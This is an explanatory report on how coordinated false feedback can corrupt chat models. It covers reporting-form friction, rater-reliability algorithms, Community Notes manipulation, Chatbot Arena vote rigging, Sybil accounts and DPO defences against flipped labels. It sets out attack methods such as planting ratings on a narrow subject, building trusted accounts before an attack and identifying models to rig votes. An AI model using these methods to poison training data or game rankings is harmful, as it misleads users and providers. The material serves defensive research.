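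Wikipedia didn't meet that condition. One critic complained that the Foundation had launched the tool without protection against abuse, and Keyes conceded that there were probably too few people to deal with all the comments. The most popular opinion in the vote The ed17 describes was that the tool was useless. A year later the Foundation proposed removing it from the English and French Wikipedias and giving editors two weeks to save any comments they wanted to keep (Florin, 2014, *Article feedback/Version 5/Report*).

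### When the flag button is harder to reach

When *The New York Times* redesigned its comment section in November 2011, it came close to testing how an extra step affects flags, rather than edits or comments. The button for reporting abuse, previously visible on every comment, now appeared only when a reader moved the cursor over the comment. *10 Things We Learned by Analyzing 9 Million Comments from The New York Times* (2016), by Muddiman and Stroud of the Center for Media Engagement, found that the share of comments readers flagged fell from 4.6% in the year before the redesign to 1.2% in the year after.

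The comments hadn't become that much politer, since the share containing words such as "liar" or "bigot" fell by only about one percentage point. The number of comments rose from 134,229 in February 2011 to 239,512 in February 2012, which could lower the percentage flagged even if readers flagged as often as before. But at the average rates, roughly 6,200 comments would have been flagged in the first month and 2,900 in the second, so the number of flagged comments also fell by about half. The redesign also moved the comments to the same page as the article, and other changes that year may have contributed to the drop.

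Muddiman and Stroud didn't measure flag accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the lost flags were good or bad. But there is little reason to expect hiding the button to deter dishonest users more than honest ones. It mostly stops people who don't know the button exists, and someone who has come to flag a dozen comments only has to find it once.

Long forms for reporting illegal posts have had the different effect of redirecting complaints. Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, users could report a post as illegal as well as for breaking a platform's own rules. *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin, 2025) describes earlier research that counted the clicks each route took on Facebook and Twitter and examined how the two companies nudged people towards the platform's own rules. The number of legal complaints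 is therefore a poor measure of how much illegal material users saw.

The same could happen in a chat service that makes users fill out a long form to flag an answer but lets them give a thumbs-down with one click. Some users who would have flagged a dangerous answer will just click thumbs-down, so the provider gets only a rating instead of a flag that a person would have read.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a successor of sorts to NetzDG. Article 16 requires platforms to offer an accessible, user-friendly way to report illegal content. It also provides for reports that explain why the content is illegal, give the sender's name and email address, and include a statement of good faith. These details would help a platform spot abuse, but they also burden the person reporting. In 12 interviews, Sekwenz and colleagues showed diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's reporting forms to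 regulators and people who report content professionally. The experts thought the number of screens, the legal wording and the mention of legal consequences would put people off. Some worried about the loss of anonymity, and a lawyer pointed out that someone who files a report might have to face the other side's lawyer in court.

One expert imagined a user giving up partway through the form, having "just wanted to, you know, put an asterisk on this horrible video". These are informed guesses, since Sekwenz and colleagues didn't interview or observe any users. Even the experts found the forms confusing. Facebook had four versions for different EU countries, and none of the participants, including the regulators, had known that.

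### The Commission's case against Meta

Regulators have since acted on the view that long forms lose good reports. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*, the Commission said that Meta seemed to impose "several unnecessary steps and additional demands on users" and to use deceptive designs that could be "confusing and dissuading". Meta denied breaking the law, saying that it had changed its reporting options since the Digital Services Act came into force and was confident that they complied.

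The dispute over these forms ended on 30 November 2026, when the European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) adds that Meta will fill in the name and web address for logged-in users, let them pick a category such as fraud instead of requiring a legal explanation, and drop messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. The Commission closed this part of its investigation without fining Meta, but other parts remain open, including those on political content and deceptive advertising.

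Small losses at each click can add up. If, for illustration, 5% of people gave up at every click, nine unnecessary clicks would lose 37% of them and eighteen would lose 60%. The Commission's announcements don't include a count of the reports that Meta's forms prevented, but Meta will soon be able to supply one. Publishing how many reports it receives before and after the change, and what share of them its reviewers uphold, would provide the most direct evidence so far on whether a long form improves flag accuracy.

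### A step selects for motivation

People are more likely to complete a form the more they want the result, and the form takes as long for someone telling the truth as for someone lying. This helped the administrators on the wikis, because most vandals cared little about what they were doing. An organised group cares a great deal, so a form is less likely to deter it.

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000 flags a week from honest users, pranksters and one organised group, and then adds a form. Honest users complete the form at the same rate as good edits survived on the wikis. The completion rates for the pranksters and the organised group are assumptions.

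| Sender | Flags before | Completion rate | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 900 | 66% | 594 |
| Pranksters | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Organised group | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64% | 638 |

Flag accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and a provider that looks only at this number will conclude that the form works. Meanwhile the organised group's share of all flags has risen from 4% to 6%. The general rule is

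new share = old share × (group's completion rate / average completion rate),

so any group that is more determined than the average user gains from a step, whatever it wants.

The group gains most on its chosen subject, where its influence depends on its share of the labels on that question, as we saw in the arithmetic of planted labels. Suppose the group marks a correct answer about a medicine as wrong 40 times, while honest users mark it as right 50 times. If the service requires a reason for every rating, and the completion rates are as before, 38 false ratings remain against 33 honest ones. The group now has a majority on this question, even though the data as a whole became cleaner that week.

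Providers more often ask for a reason only with a thumbs-down. In this example, that would leave the 50 honest thumbs-ups untouched, so the honest users would still win. But it would not stop a group from sending false thumbs-ups, and it would reduce complaints everywhere else.

An extra step slows one person sending many flags more than it slows many people sending one flag each. If a form takes two minutes, one saboteur needs 80 minutes to send 40 flags, while 40 members of a forum need two minutes each. A provider could therefore accept a user's first few flags with a single click and ask for more detail as the number grows. This would spare most honest users, who flag rarely, but burden diligent ones, such as a patients' group that checks answers for wrong doses. Someone with 40 accounts could also send the first few flags from each account without giving more detail.

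### Forms that software fills in

The attackers discussed so far type their reports themselves. But chat models can now write a plausible complaint about almost any reply, and agents built on them can open a web page, choose a category and submit the form. Attackers who use these tools avoid the effort that was supposed to deter them, while honest users still have to do the work themselves.

In the earlier deterrence example, 1,000 false labels cost an attacker $400. If software cuts the cost of each submission from 20 cents to a tenth of a cent, those labels cost $2. The attacker still needs accounts, which may then be the larger expense.

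There is little direct evidence on automated flagging, but two findings from 2026 show that neither creating accounts nor writing the text is a serious obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says that scammers created fake accounts to post large volumes of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, often automatically. Placing an advertisement takes more work than sending a flag, but scammers make money from it, whereas most people who dislike a chat model's answers would not profit from flagging them. The Commission also found, again provisionally, that Meta gave users inadequate tools to report these advertisements. If that is right, victims had trouble reporting advertisements that scammers could post automatically.

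In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, simulated complaints were specific enough to help models repair faulty replies. Those complaints were true, but false ones can be just as specific, and reviewers can no longer take a well-written reason as a sign that a person cared enough to write it. The reason is still useful as a claim to check against the conversation.

Automation could also help honest users. Meta has promised to fill in the name and address of the post. A chat service could go further and use the conversation to draft a reason for the report, which the user could then correct. The user would still have to notice the fault and decide to report it. An attacker who has already automated everything gains nothing from the draft, so AI agents are a reason to make forms shorter.

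### Who drops out

A form changes which users the provider hears from, even when there are no attackers. The experts interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues expected people to keep going if a post affected them personally and to give up if they were casual users, wanted to stay anonymous or found the legal terms hard to follow. In a chat service, those who give up would probably include people writing in a second language and people who had asked about something embarrassing.

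Survey researchers call the resulting error non-response bias. Let p be the chance that a user completes the form and y be what that user would answer. The average answer among those who respond then differs from the true average by

Cov(p, y) / average p,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with high values of y are more likely to respond and negative if they are less likely. If willingness to respond has nothing to do with the answer, the bias is zero, however few people respond.

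For example, suppose that half of a service's users think its replies are too long. The provider asks users to explain in writing what they think of the length. People who like short texts are the least inclined to write one, so 2% of them respond, compared with 6% of the others. Among the responses, only

2 / (2 + 6) = 25%

say that the replies are too long, when the true figure is 50%. Every response is honest, and collecting ten times as many would give the same 25%. A model trained on these labels would learn to write at a length that suits people who enjoy writing feedback.

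Flags can be highly accurate even when an extra step has removed more correct reports from one group than from another. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers about tax to native English speakers and 1,000 to immigrants, and 10% of each group would flag them with one click. If they must instead fill in a form in legal English, 6% of the native speakers and 2% of the immigrants still flag them. All 80 flags are correct, but a provider that assigns engineers by number of complaints will put three times as much effort into the native speakers' problems.

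Deterring honest reports does more damage if the provider treats missing feedback as a label, as Meta did with missing hearts. If a service counts replies without a thumbs-down as acceptable, it labels a bad reply as good each time the form deters an honest complaint.

Statisticians can correct for non-response by giving more weight to people who seldom answer. In the example about length, triple-counting responses from people who prefer short replies would restore the true 50%. The provider would first have to know who those people are and how often they respond, which is hard to learn from a thumbs-down with the user's identity removed. The correction would also triple the influence of anyone who pretended to prefer short replies.

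## Telling coordinated false flags from honest disagreement

A longer form takes more time for everyone, including honest users. A provider can instead give less weight to accounts that have given unreliable ratings before or that seem to act together, which takes no extra time for honest users. However, a person who lies can leave exactly the same ratings as a person who merely disagrees.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

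The oldest method works without any known correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, describes two alternating steps. One step estimates the true answers, giving some observers more weight than others. The other compares each observer's reports with those estimates and updates the error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

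Suppose seven people rate the same 20 replies as good or bad. Four are honest, but Ann makes two mistakes, and Ben, Cat and Dan make one each. The other three are colluders, who rate 14 replies truthfully and lie about six that mention a rival's product. One of Ann's mistakes is about one of those six, so the majority vote on that reply is wrong, four to three. The majority is right about the other 19.

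| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Odds of being right | Agreement after one correction | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 19 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Ben, Cat and Dan (each) | 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| Colluders (each) | 75% | 3 to 1 | 70% | 7 to 3 |

If the raters make their errors independently, their odds multiply. On the disputed reply, the wrong answer gets 19 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 513 and the right one gets 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, so the right answer now has a 59% chance. Accepting it changes everyone's agreement score, and the next round raises the chance to 98%. (The full method keeps separate error rates for good and bad replies and works with probabilities throughout, but the principle is the same.)

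If two more colluders join, the five of them outvote the four honest raters on all six replies about the product. They then agree with the majority on every reply and score 100%, while Ann scores 70% and the other honest raters 65%. Further rounds only reinforce the mistake, because the method treats the colluders' ratings as five independent judgments when they are one judgment submitted five times.

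A rater can also look reliable while ignoring quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that a partisan's ratings are predictable, so a model that uses consistency as a measure of quality will score the partisan as reliable.

### When a reply has only one reader

The example assumed that seven people rated the same reply, but a chat reply normally has only one reader.

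A provider could group similar prompts and compare the ratings within each group, but the replies in a group may differ. Suppose 100 people ask about the dose of a medicine, and the model gives 95 of them the right number and five a dangerous one. If one of those five notices and clicks thumbs-down, that accurate rating looks like an outlier. The provider therefore has to group replies by their factual claims, using software that reads private conversations and can tell 5 milligrams from 50. Grouping also helps least with narrow subjects, where the only similar prompts may be the attacker's own.

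The provider can also show the same reply to other users or to paid raters. This produces a real second rating from someone the provider chooses. However, it exposes a private conversation unless someone removes the personal details, and a randomly chosen user may not know the right dose either. At 10 cents per opinion, three opinions on each of a million ratings would cost $300,000. Checking a random 1% would cost $3,000, which is enough to estimate how reliable the most active raters are but not to correct most individual labels.

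### Meta's experiment with trolls

Ju and colleagues looked for suspicious labels without using second ratings. They split the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They treated labels that contradicted the model as suspicious, along with users who had many such labels.

The experiment is the closest direct test of filtering trolls from a chatbot's feedback, though it dates from 2022. The researchers used a small safety classifier and made half of the simulated users trolls, as in their comparison of lies with carelessness. Each user labelled about ten messages. The table gives the share of test messages that the final classifier got wrong.

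| Filter | Honest users only | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

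Judging the user as well as the label clearly helped against ordinary trolls. A filter that did both removed most of the damage, although only 54% of the examples it discarded in that test should have been discarded.

The results in the last column, for users Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", are more worrying because the three realistic filters in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the kind these trolls mislabelled, so the model had no basis for detecting that the trolls' labels were wrong. An attacker who gives a thumbs-up to plausible falsehoods on a subject nobody else rates creates the same problem.

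Filtering out users who disagree with a model can also remove honest feedback. If the model is wrong about something, every correction counts as disagreement, so the filter may discard the labels most needed to fix the error.

Ju and colleagues then tried a related filter on 527 real messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages again worked better than judging each message alone. They used the filter to find bad messages rather than false labels, because these users had not supplied any labels. The following year, *Learning to love diligent trolls* examined trolls who agree among themselves. Meta still did no major filtering when it later trained on heart reactions.

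### Learning whom to trust from checked cases

A provider that checks some flags itself no longer has to assume the majority is right. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) introduces Detective, an algorithm for a social network where users flag false news. Each day it sends a few stories to an expert and uses the verdicts to update its estimates of how often each user flags false stories and how often they leave true ones alone.

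Suppose one story in five is false, so the odds that a story is false are 1 to 4. A flag from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the chance that the story is false to 69%. A flag from someone who is wrong 90% of the time divides the odds by 9, which lowers the chance to about 3%. If the provider knows which users are which, it can therefore learn as much from a consistent liar's flag as from an honest expert's.

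Detective draws each user's accuracy at random from the range that the user's record allows, so it sometimes tests flags from users with little track record instead of checking the stories that look worst. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that an algorithm without such exploration can keep relying on a user who is barely better than chance and never identify another user who is always right.

In a simulation on a Facebook network of 4,039 users, with 25 new stories and five expert checks a round, the Detective algorithm performed nearly as well as a version that knew every user's accuracy in advance. It still worked when most users were spammers. But the simulation assumed that spammers lied at a fixed rate on every subject and independently of one another, and neither assumption holds for a group that coordinates to lie about one company and tells the truth about everything else.

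Chat also provides far fewer flags per person. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day and rates one reply in a thousand leaves about seven ratings a year. If the provider checks a tenth of them, it will check one about every 16 months. It can therefore learn how reliable heavy raters are, including an attacker who sends hundreds of ratings from one account, but not how reliable ordinary users are. Anthropic and Google say they remove the link between feedback and account, and a provider that does this has to calculate any weight first.

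### Accounts that act alike

Accounts that look respectable individually may look suspicious together, for instance if they rate the same subjects within the same hour and give nearly identical reasons. Attackers can easily disguise the timing and wording by using a program to spread the ratings over several weeks and a chat model to phrase each complaint differently. The target is harder to disguise, because a narrow attack works by concentrating labels on one subject.

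Suppose a million users each leave seven ratings a year, spread evenly over 10,000 subjects. Any two users are very unlikely to have three subjects in common, but there are 500 billion pairs of users, so about 3,700 pairs will match by chance. A provider that suspended every matching pair would punish thousands of innocent people. Forty accounts that share the same three subjects would almost never occur by chance, but they could still be a patients' group or students with the same homework.

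X faces this problem in Community Notes, where users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Stanford and X, describes how the company looks for raters whose ratings are unusually correlated. X may drop those ratings or recalculate note scores without them to see which change most.

Recalculating works well for chat. If the label on an answer about a medicine depends entirely on one cluster of accounts, the provider can have an expert check the answer, then keep the patients' true reports and reject a competitor's false ones without guessing at motives. Selvam and colleagues left this safeguard out of their analysis, so they give no figure for how many campaigns it catches.

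### Agreement across a divide

Community Notes also protects against groups through its scoring. It displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The model predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the general average, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings and which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. To be shown, a note needs an iₙ above about 0.4.

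With the raters' positions fixed, finding iₙ amounts to drawing a line through a note's ratings and measuring its height at the neutral viewpoint, after subtracting the averages. Suppose 100 raters at −0.5 all rate a note 1, and ten raters at +0.5 all rate it 0. Although 91% found it helpful, the height at the neutral point is only 0.5. A thousand more supporters at −0.5 wouldn't change that. A note that 80% of each side finds helpful reaches 0.8. (This leaves out the penalties that the real system uses to keep its estimates stable.)

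The drawback is that many good notes never appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes deserved to appear. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, and some other settings were changed, it missed 30% to 40% even in favourable conditions. It missed more than 80% when honest raters varied greatly in generosity.

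Dishonest raters did more damage. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, the algorithm displayed no helpful notes. It normally excludes raters who agree with its decisions less than two thirds of the time, but by then the dishonest raters were influencing those decisions. A coordinated group of about 20% could suppress every helpful note on one side without affecting the other. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

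Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying iₙ in the formula by a reliability score for each rater, which is high if that person's ratings track note quality after accounting for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy. Simulated attacks also changed its scores less than the standard formula's.

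Chat providers would struggle to copy either version, because they can't place users on a scale of viewpoints unless those users have rated many of the same replies. The method also produces no label where the two sides disagree, even if one of them is plainly wrong. If people who believe that vaccines cause autism reject a correct answer, that answer goes unlabelled. This is better for training than a false label, but it doesn't help the model learn the truth.

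### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chat models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models chosen at random, and votes for the better one. Developers benefit commercially from a high rank, so they have a motive to cheat.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker can recognise a model by its choice of words with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes.

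| Goal for the chosen model | Votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send about 60 prompts for every useful vote, because the chosen model seldom appears. Without defences this is still cheap. Huang and colleagues put the cost at about $440, nearly all of it for building the tool that recognises the model. With defences, the cost becomes

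(prompts / limit per account) × price of an account + prompts × price of each prompt + cost of the tool.

Requiring logins makes each account more expensive for an attacker, and rate limits mean the attacker needs more of them. For example, if each account cost $3 and were limited to 50 prompts, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth place to first would cost about $12,000 more. Refusing repeated prompts could add far more, about $450,000, because Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing the tool that recognises models from their replies costs $2.20 for each new prompt. That estimate may be much too high, because Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, built a tool that also recognised models from replies to prompts it had not seen.

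Anomaly detection compares each user's votes with those of typical users. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. Arena could catch the second group by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for users whose votes match the alterations. But larger alterations would make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

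Min and colleagues also made the attack more efficient by including votes between other models. Arena calculates all its scores together, so these votes can help the attacker's model, for example by lowering the rival just above it. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in matchups that included the model. They report that even a few hundred votes can improve a model's ranking.

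One filter tested against the attack discards improbable results, such as a win for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning according to the scores. The attack still gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard votes from honest people who preferred the weaker model's answer, and votes should record that disagreement.

Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already had bot detection and rate limits, and were adding logins and more bot tests. A chat service is easier to attack than Arena in one respect, because the attacker chooses the subject and doesn't have to wait for a particular model to appear.

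### What another account costs

Rate limits and agreement scores apply to accounts, and one person can own many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a peer-to-peer network without a central authority to certify identities cannot rule out one person posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone has equal computing resources. A chat company is a central authority and could certify its users, but certification works only if each person gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method of ensuring this.

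Account checks make each account cost an attacker money. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a phone number X will accept costs about $3 a month. At that price, if a provider accepted only one rating per account on a subject, the 200 planted ratings in the experiments with false facts and insecure code would cost $600. Accepting ratings only from subscribers who pay $20 a month would raise the cost to $4,000, but it would also exclude ratings from everyone who uses the free service.

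Identity documents are harder to acquire in bulk. But people who have asked about an illness or an abusive partner may not want their passport linked to the conversation, and a document check can't stop a group from recruiting real people, as the Vietnamese network did. When the wikis required an account, they lost about six good edits for every bad one they prevented, and requiring a passport would be a much greater demand.

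A provider can limit these losses by requiring verification only on questions of taste, where it matters how many people hold a view, and letting anyone report a factual error. It then has to check whether its verified users are typical of its users as a whole.

### A sincere minority

Suppose 30 wheelchair users among 1,000 raters mark down answers that call a railway station accessible because it has a lift. They know the lift doesn't reach the platforms. The other raters have never needed the lift and mark the answers up.

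If half of the wheelchair users' ratings concern such stations and they agree with the majority on everything else, their agreement score is 50%, and Dawid and Skene's method gives their ratings no weight. If they rate only answers about such stations, their score approaches zero, and the method treats each thumbs-down as evidence that the answer is good. Comparing ratings with the model's own predictions fails in the same way. A search for accounts that act alike finds 30 with the same target and similar complaints. Community Notes' formula may attribute their ratings to viewpoint.

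Thirty people paid to lie could produce the same pattern of ratings as thirty honest users, so better statistics on those ratings can't separate the two groups. A reviewer can separate them by checking the ratings against a plan of the station. If the reviewer checks five of the disputed ratings at random and all five are right, the provider has good reason to trust the group on this subject and to look for more errors of the same kind. A cluster that disagrees with everyone else should therefore go to the front of the queue for checking. The reviewer also has to know what to look for, since one who only confirms that the station has a lift will side with the majority.

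Ratings that reflect taste can't be checked for accuracy. If a minority of users wants formal replies and the majority wants casual ones, neither group's ratings are false, and training the model on one preference for everyone would be a mistake.

### Patient accounts

An attacker can also earn a good record by rating honestly whenever they have no reason to lie. If three accounts that have been right 19 times out of 20 then back a lie, their combined odds are 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 to 1. That outweighs eight honest newcomers with odds of 3 to 1 each, whose combined odds are 6,561 to 1. Keeping a separate record for each subject would help, because accurate ratings of recipes would then earn no trust on medicines, but few users rate enough replies on any one subject to build a record.

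Selvam and colleagues simulated such an attack on Community Notes. Each of 100 accounts rated 100 existing notes in a way meant to give it a chosen viewpoint, and together the accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints. When accounts from both sides then support a bad note, the algorithm counts their coordinated ratings as agreement between people who usually disagree. With the viewpoints the simulated accounts reached, 7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten such ratings to qualify for display. With more extreme viewpoints than those accounts reached, the share was up to 10.7%.

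The attack would cost an estimated $30.50 per note, including $30 for ten accounts. That estimate omits the work of building the accounts' records. At the paper's price of five cents a rating, having each account submit 100 ratings would add $50 in total, so the attack would still be cheap. X's other safeguards, which the simulation left out, would make the attack harder.

X responded by giving attackers less freedom to choose what they rate. It now calculates a second score from ratings it has requested, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asks only 1% of accounts about a given note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number selected, which raises the cost to around $3,000.

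A chat provider could remove personal details from a disputed reply and send it to randomly chosen raters, instead of relying on ratings from whoever happened to rate it. Asking users for ratings at random moments in their own chats would protect the provider much less, because an attacker can start thousands of chats about the same subject and be asked to rate many of them.

Accounts that build up a record before an attack also become easier to find each time they act together. An attacker with many targets therefore has to keep buying accounts and building up their records, but someone who wants to plant a single falsehood about one company needs to use them only once.

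## Training methods that limit what any group of users can do

An account that submits only one false label leaves almost no pattern to detect, so some false labels will get into the training data. Training methods can still limit the damage, and several have a proven bound on it. But each proof relies on an assumption about the false labels, such as that they are random or come from only a few accounts, and an attacker can deliberately violate that assumption.

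### Correcting for random errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance f of pointing the wrong way, independently of the others. They replace the DPO loss with

corrected loss = [ (1 − f) × L(label as recorded) − f × L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2f),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair of replies and f is below one half. They prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that the true labels would have produced.

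For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 users prefer reply A to reply B, but 10% of all the users click the wrong button. The record will show about 810 + 10 = 820 votes for A. A model that minimises the corrected loss on this question estimates A's support as

(recorded share − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90,

which is the true figure.

In theory, the corrected version of DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, where f is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected version by reversing 40% of the labels at random and training GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, to write positive film reviews. When a separate model scored the reviews for positivity, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same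 as DPO with correct labels.

Now suppose a question about a medicine gets ten honest votes for the right answer and 40 planted votes for the wrong one. The right answer's recorded share is 20%. If 10% of labels are wrong in the dataset as a whole and the provider corrects for that, the estimate becomes

(0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125.

The correction has helped the attacker. Random errors pull every result towards 50%, so the formula pushes every result away from 50%, which in this case moves it further from the truth. Entering the question's real error rate of 80% wouldn't solve this, because the formula works only for rates below 50%. A provider that knew which questions had an 80% error rate also wouldn't need the formula.

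### A test with targeted flips

Researchers who study corruption-robust learning assume only that an attacker controls a limited number or share of the labels, not that false labels are random. They ask how much harm the attacker's worst possible choice could do. Yang and colleagues take this approach to defending DPO. In their simplified models, each flipped label has a fixed effect, so a provider can calculate its size without knowing which labels are false. Their method, trimming, discards the K pairs whose reversal would have the largest effect, where K is the largest number of false labels the provider expects.

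They prove that the error in the average push at any training step is then at most

T + K × δ / (N − K),

where N is the number of pairs, δ is the largest change that reversing any remaining label could cause, and T is the error from throwing away good data. With 10,000 pairs and at most 100 false labels, the second term is about 1% of δ. That sounds reassuring, but the whole 1% can concern one company. If one prompt in 100,000 mentions that company, a model that slanders it every time still behaves correctly on 99.999% of prompts. A guarantee about the average therefore says little about an attack on a narrow subject.

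To compare defences, Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels on 160,000 pairs drawn from Reddit. They chose labels at random, those with the largest effect, or those that would push the model towards a target opposite to what the correct labels teach. The table shows how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained by DPO on the correct labels, with zero meaning no difference.

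| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips towards a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

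The corrected loss did best against random flips. Against targeted flips it did far worse than no defence, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack it removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many correct ones, and did slightly worse than no defence.

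The methods that resisted the targeted attack did so largely by learning less from all users. WDPO, which Xu and colleagues (2025) designed for preferences that differ between populations, ended up about as far from the clean model without an attack as with one. The same pattern appears in the distance between the models' parameters. The starting model was halfway between the clean model and the attacker's target, which were 40.3 apart, so it was about 20.2 from the clean model. Under attack, ordinary DPO ended up 30.7 away from the clean model, and trimming with the penalty ended up 21.2 away. By this measure, the provider would have done slightly better to skip preference training than to use trimming with the penalty.

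Defences also do some harm when the attack is smaller than expected. When Yang and colleagues trimmed 30% of a dataset that contained no false labels, the model ended up 0.018 from the clean one, on the scale used in the table. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5% of labels flipped, every method that used the penalty produced a model further from the clean one than undefended DPO did.

These were simple linear models built on a small text encoder, not chat models, and Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test. They measured distance over all prompts, not how often an attack on one subject succeeded. Hillel and colleagues measured that success rate and call for defences, but they tested none. Providers still lack the most direct figures they would want, which are how often a narrow attack on ratings succeeds before and after a defence is added.

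The closest available evidence comes from attacks on written training examples. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on poisoned reasoning, then used DPO to train it on 10,000 clean mathematical examples. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model became worse at its legitimate tasks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. A chat service usually has to pay people to write or check such data.

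Some training needs no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a method called GRPO can score replies by fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so false ratings cannot affect the scores. But fixed rules can rarely be used to determine whether medical advice is sound or a joke is funny, and providers most want feedback on replies like these.

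### Limits on each account

Instead of guessing which labels are false, a provider can limit how much any account contributes. The number of accounts an attacker needs is then

labels needed / labels allowed per account.

An attacker would need 20 accounts if each account is limited to five labels and about 100 planted labels are enough, as in the multiple-choice test with false financial news. At $3 per phone-verified account, that costs $60, which may deter an annoyed individual but not a determined company.

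The cap on a user's ratings should apply separately to each subject. Someone who rates seven replies a year would rarely send more than five ratings about the same medicine, while the attacker has to send more. The cap should also limit the total weight of the ratings as well as their number, because with the KTO weights recommended for unbalanced data, five ratings of the scarcer kind could count as much as 75 ordinary ones.

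Clipping does something similar during training. The software adds up the push that all of one user's labels give the model, and shrinks the total if it exceeds a limit C:

user's push × min( 1, C / size of the push ).

If every planted label pushes the model in the same direction with a force of 1, and each account's total push is capped at C = 5, an account that sends 100 labels has no more effect than one that sends five.

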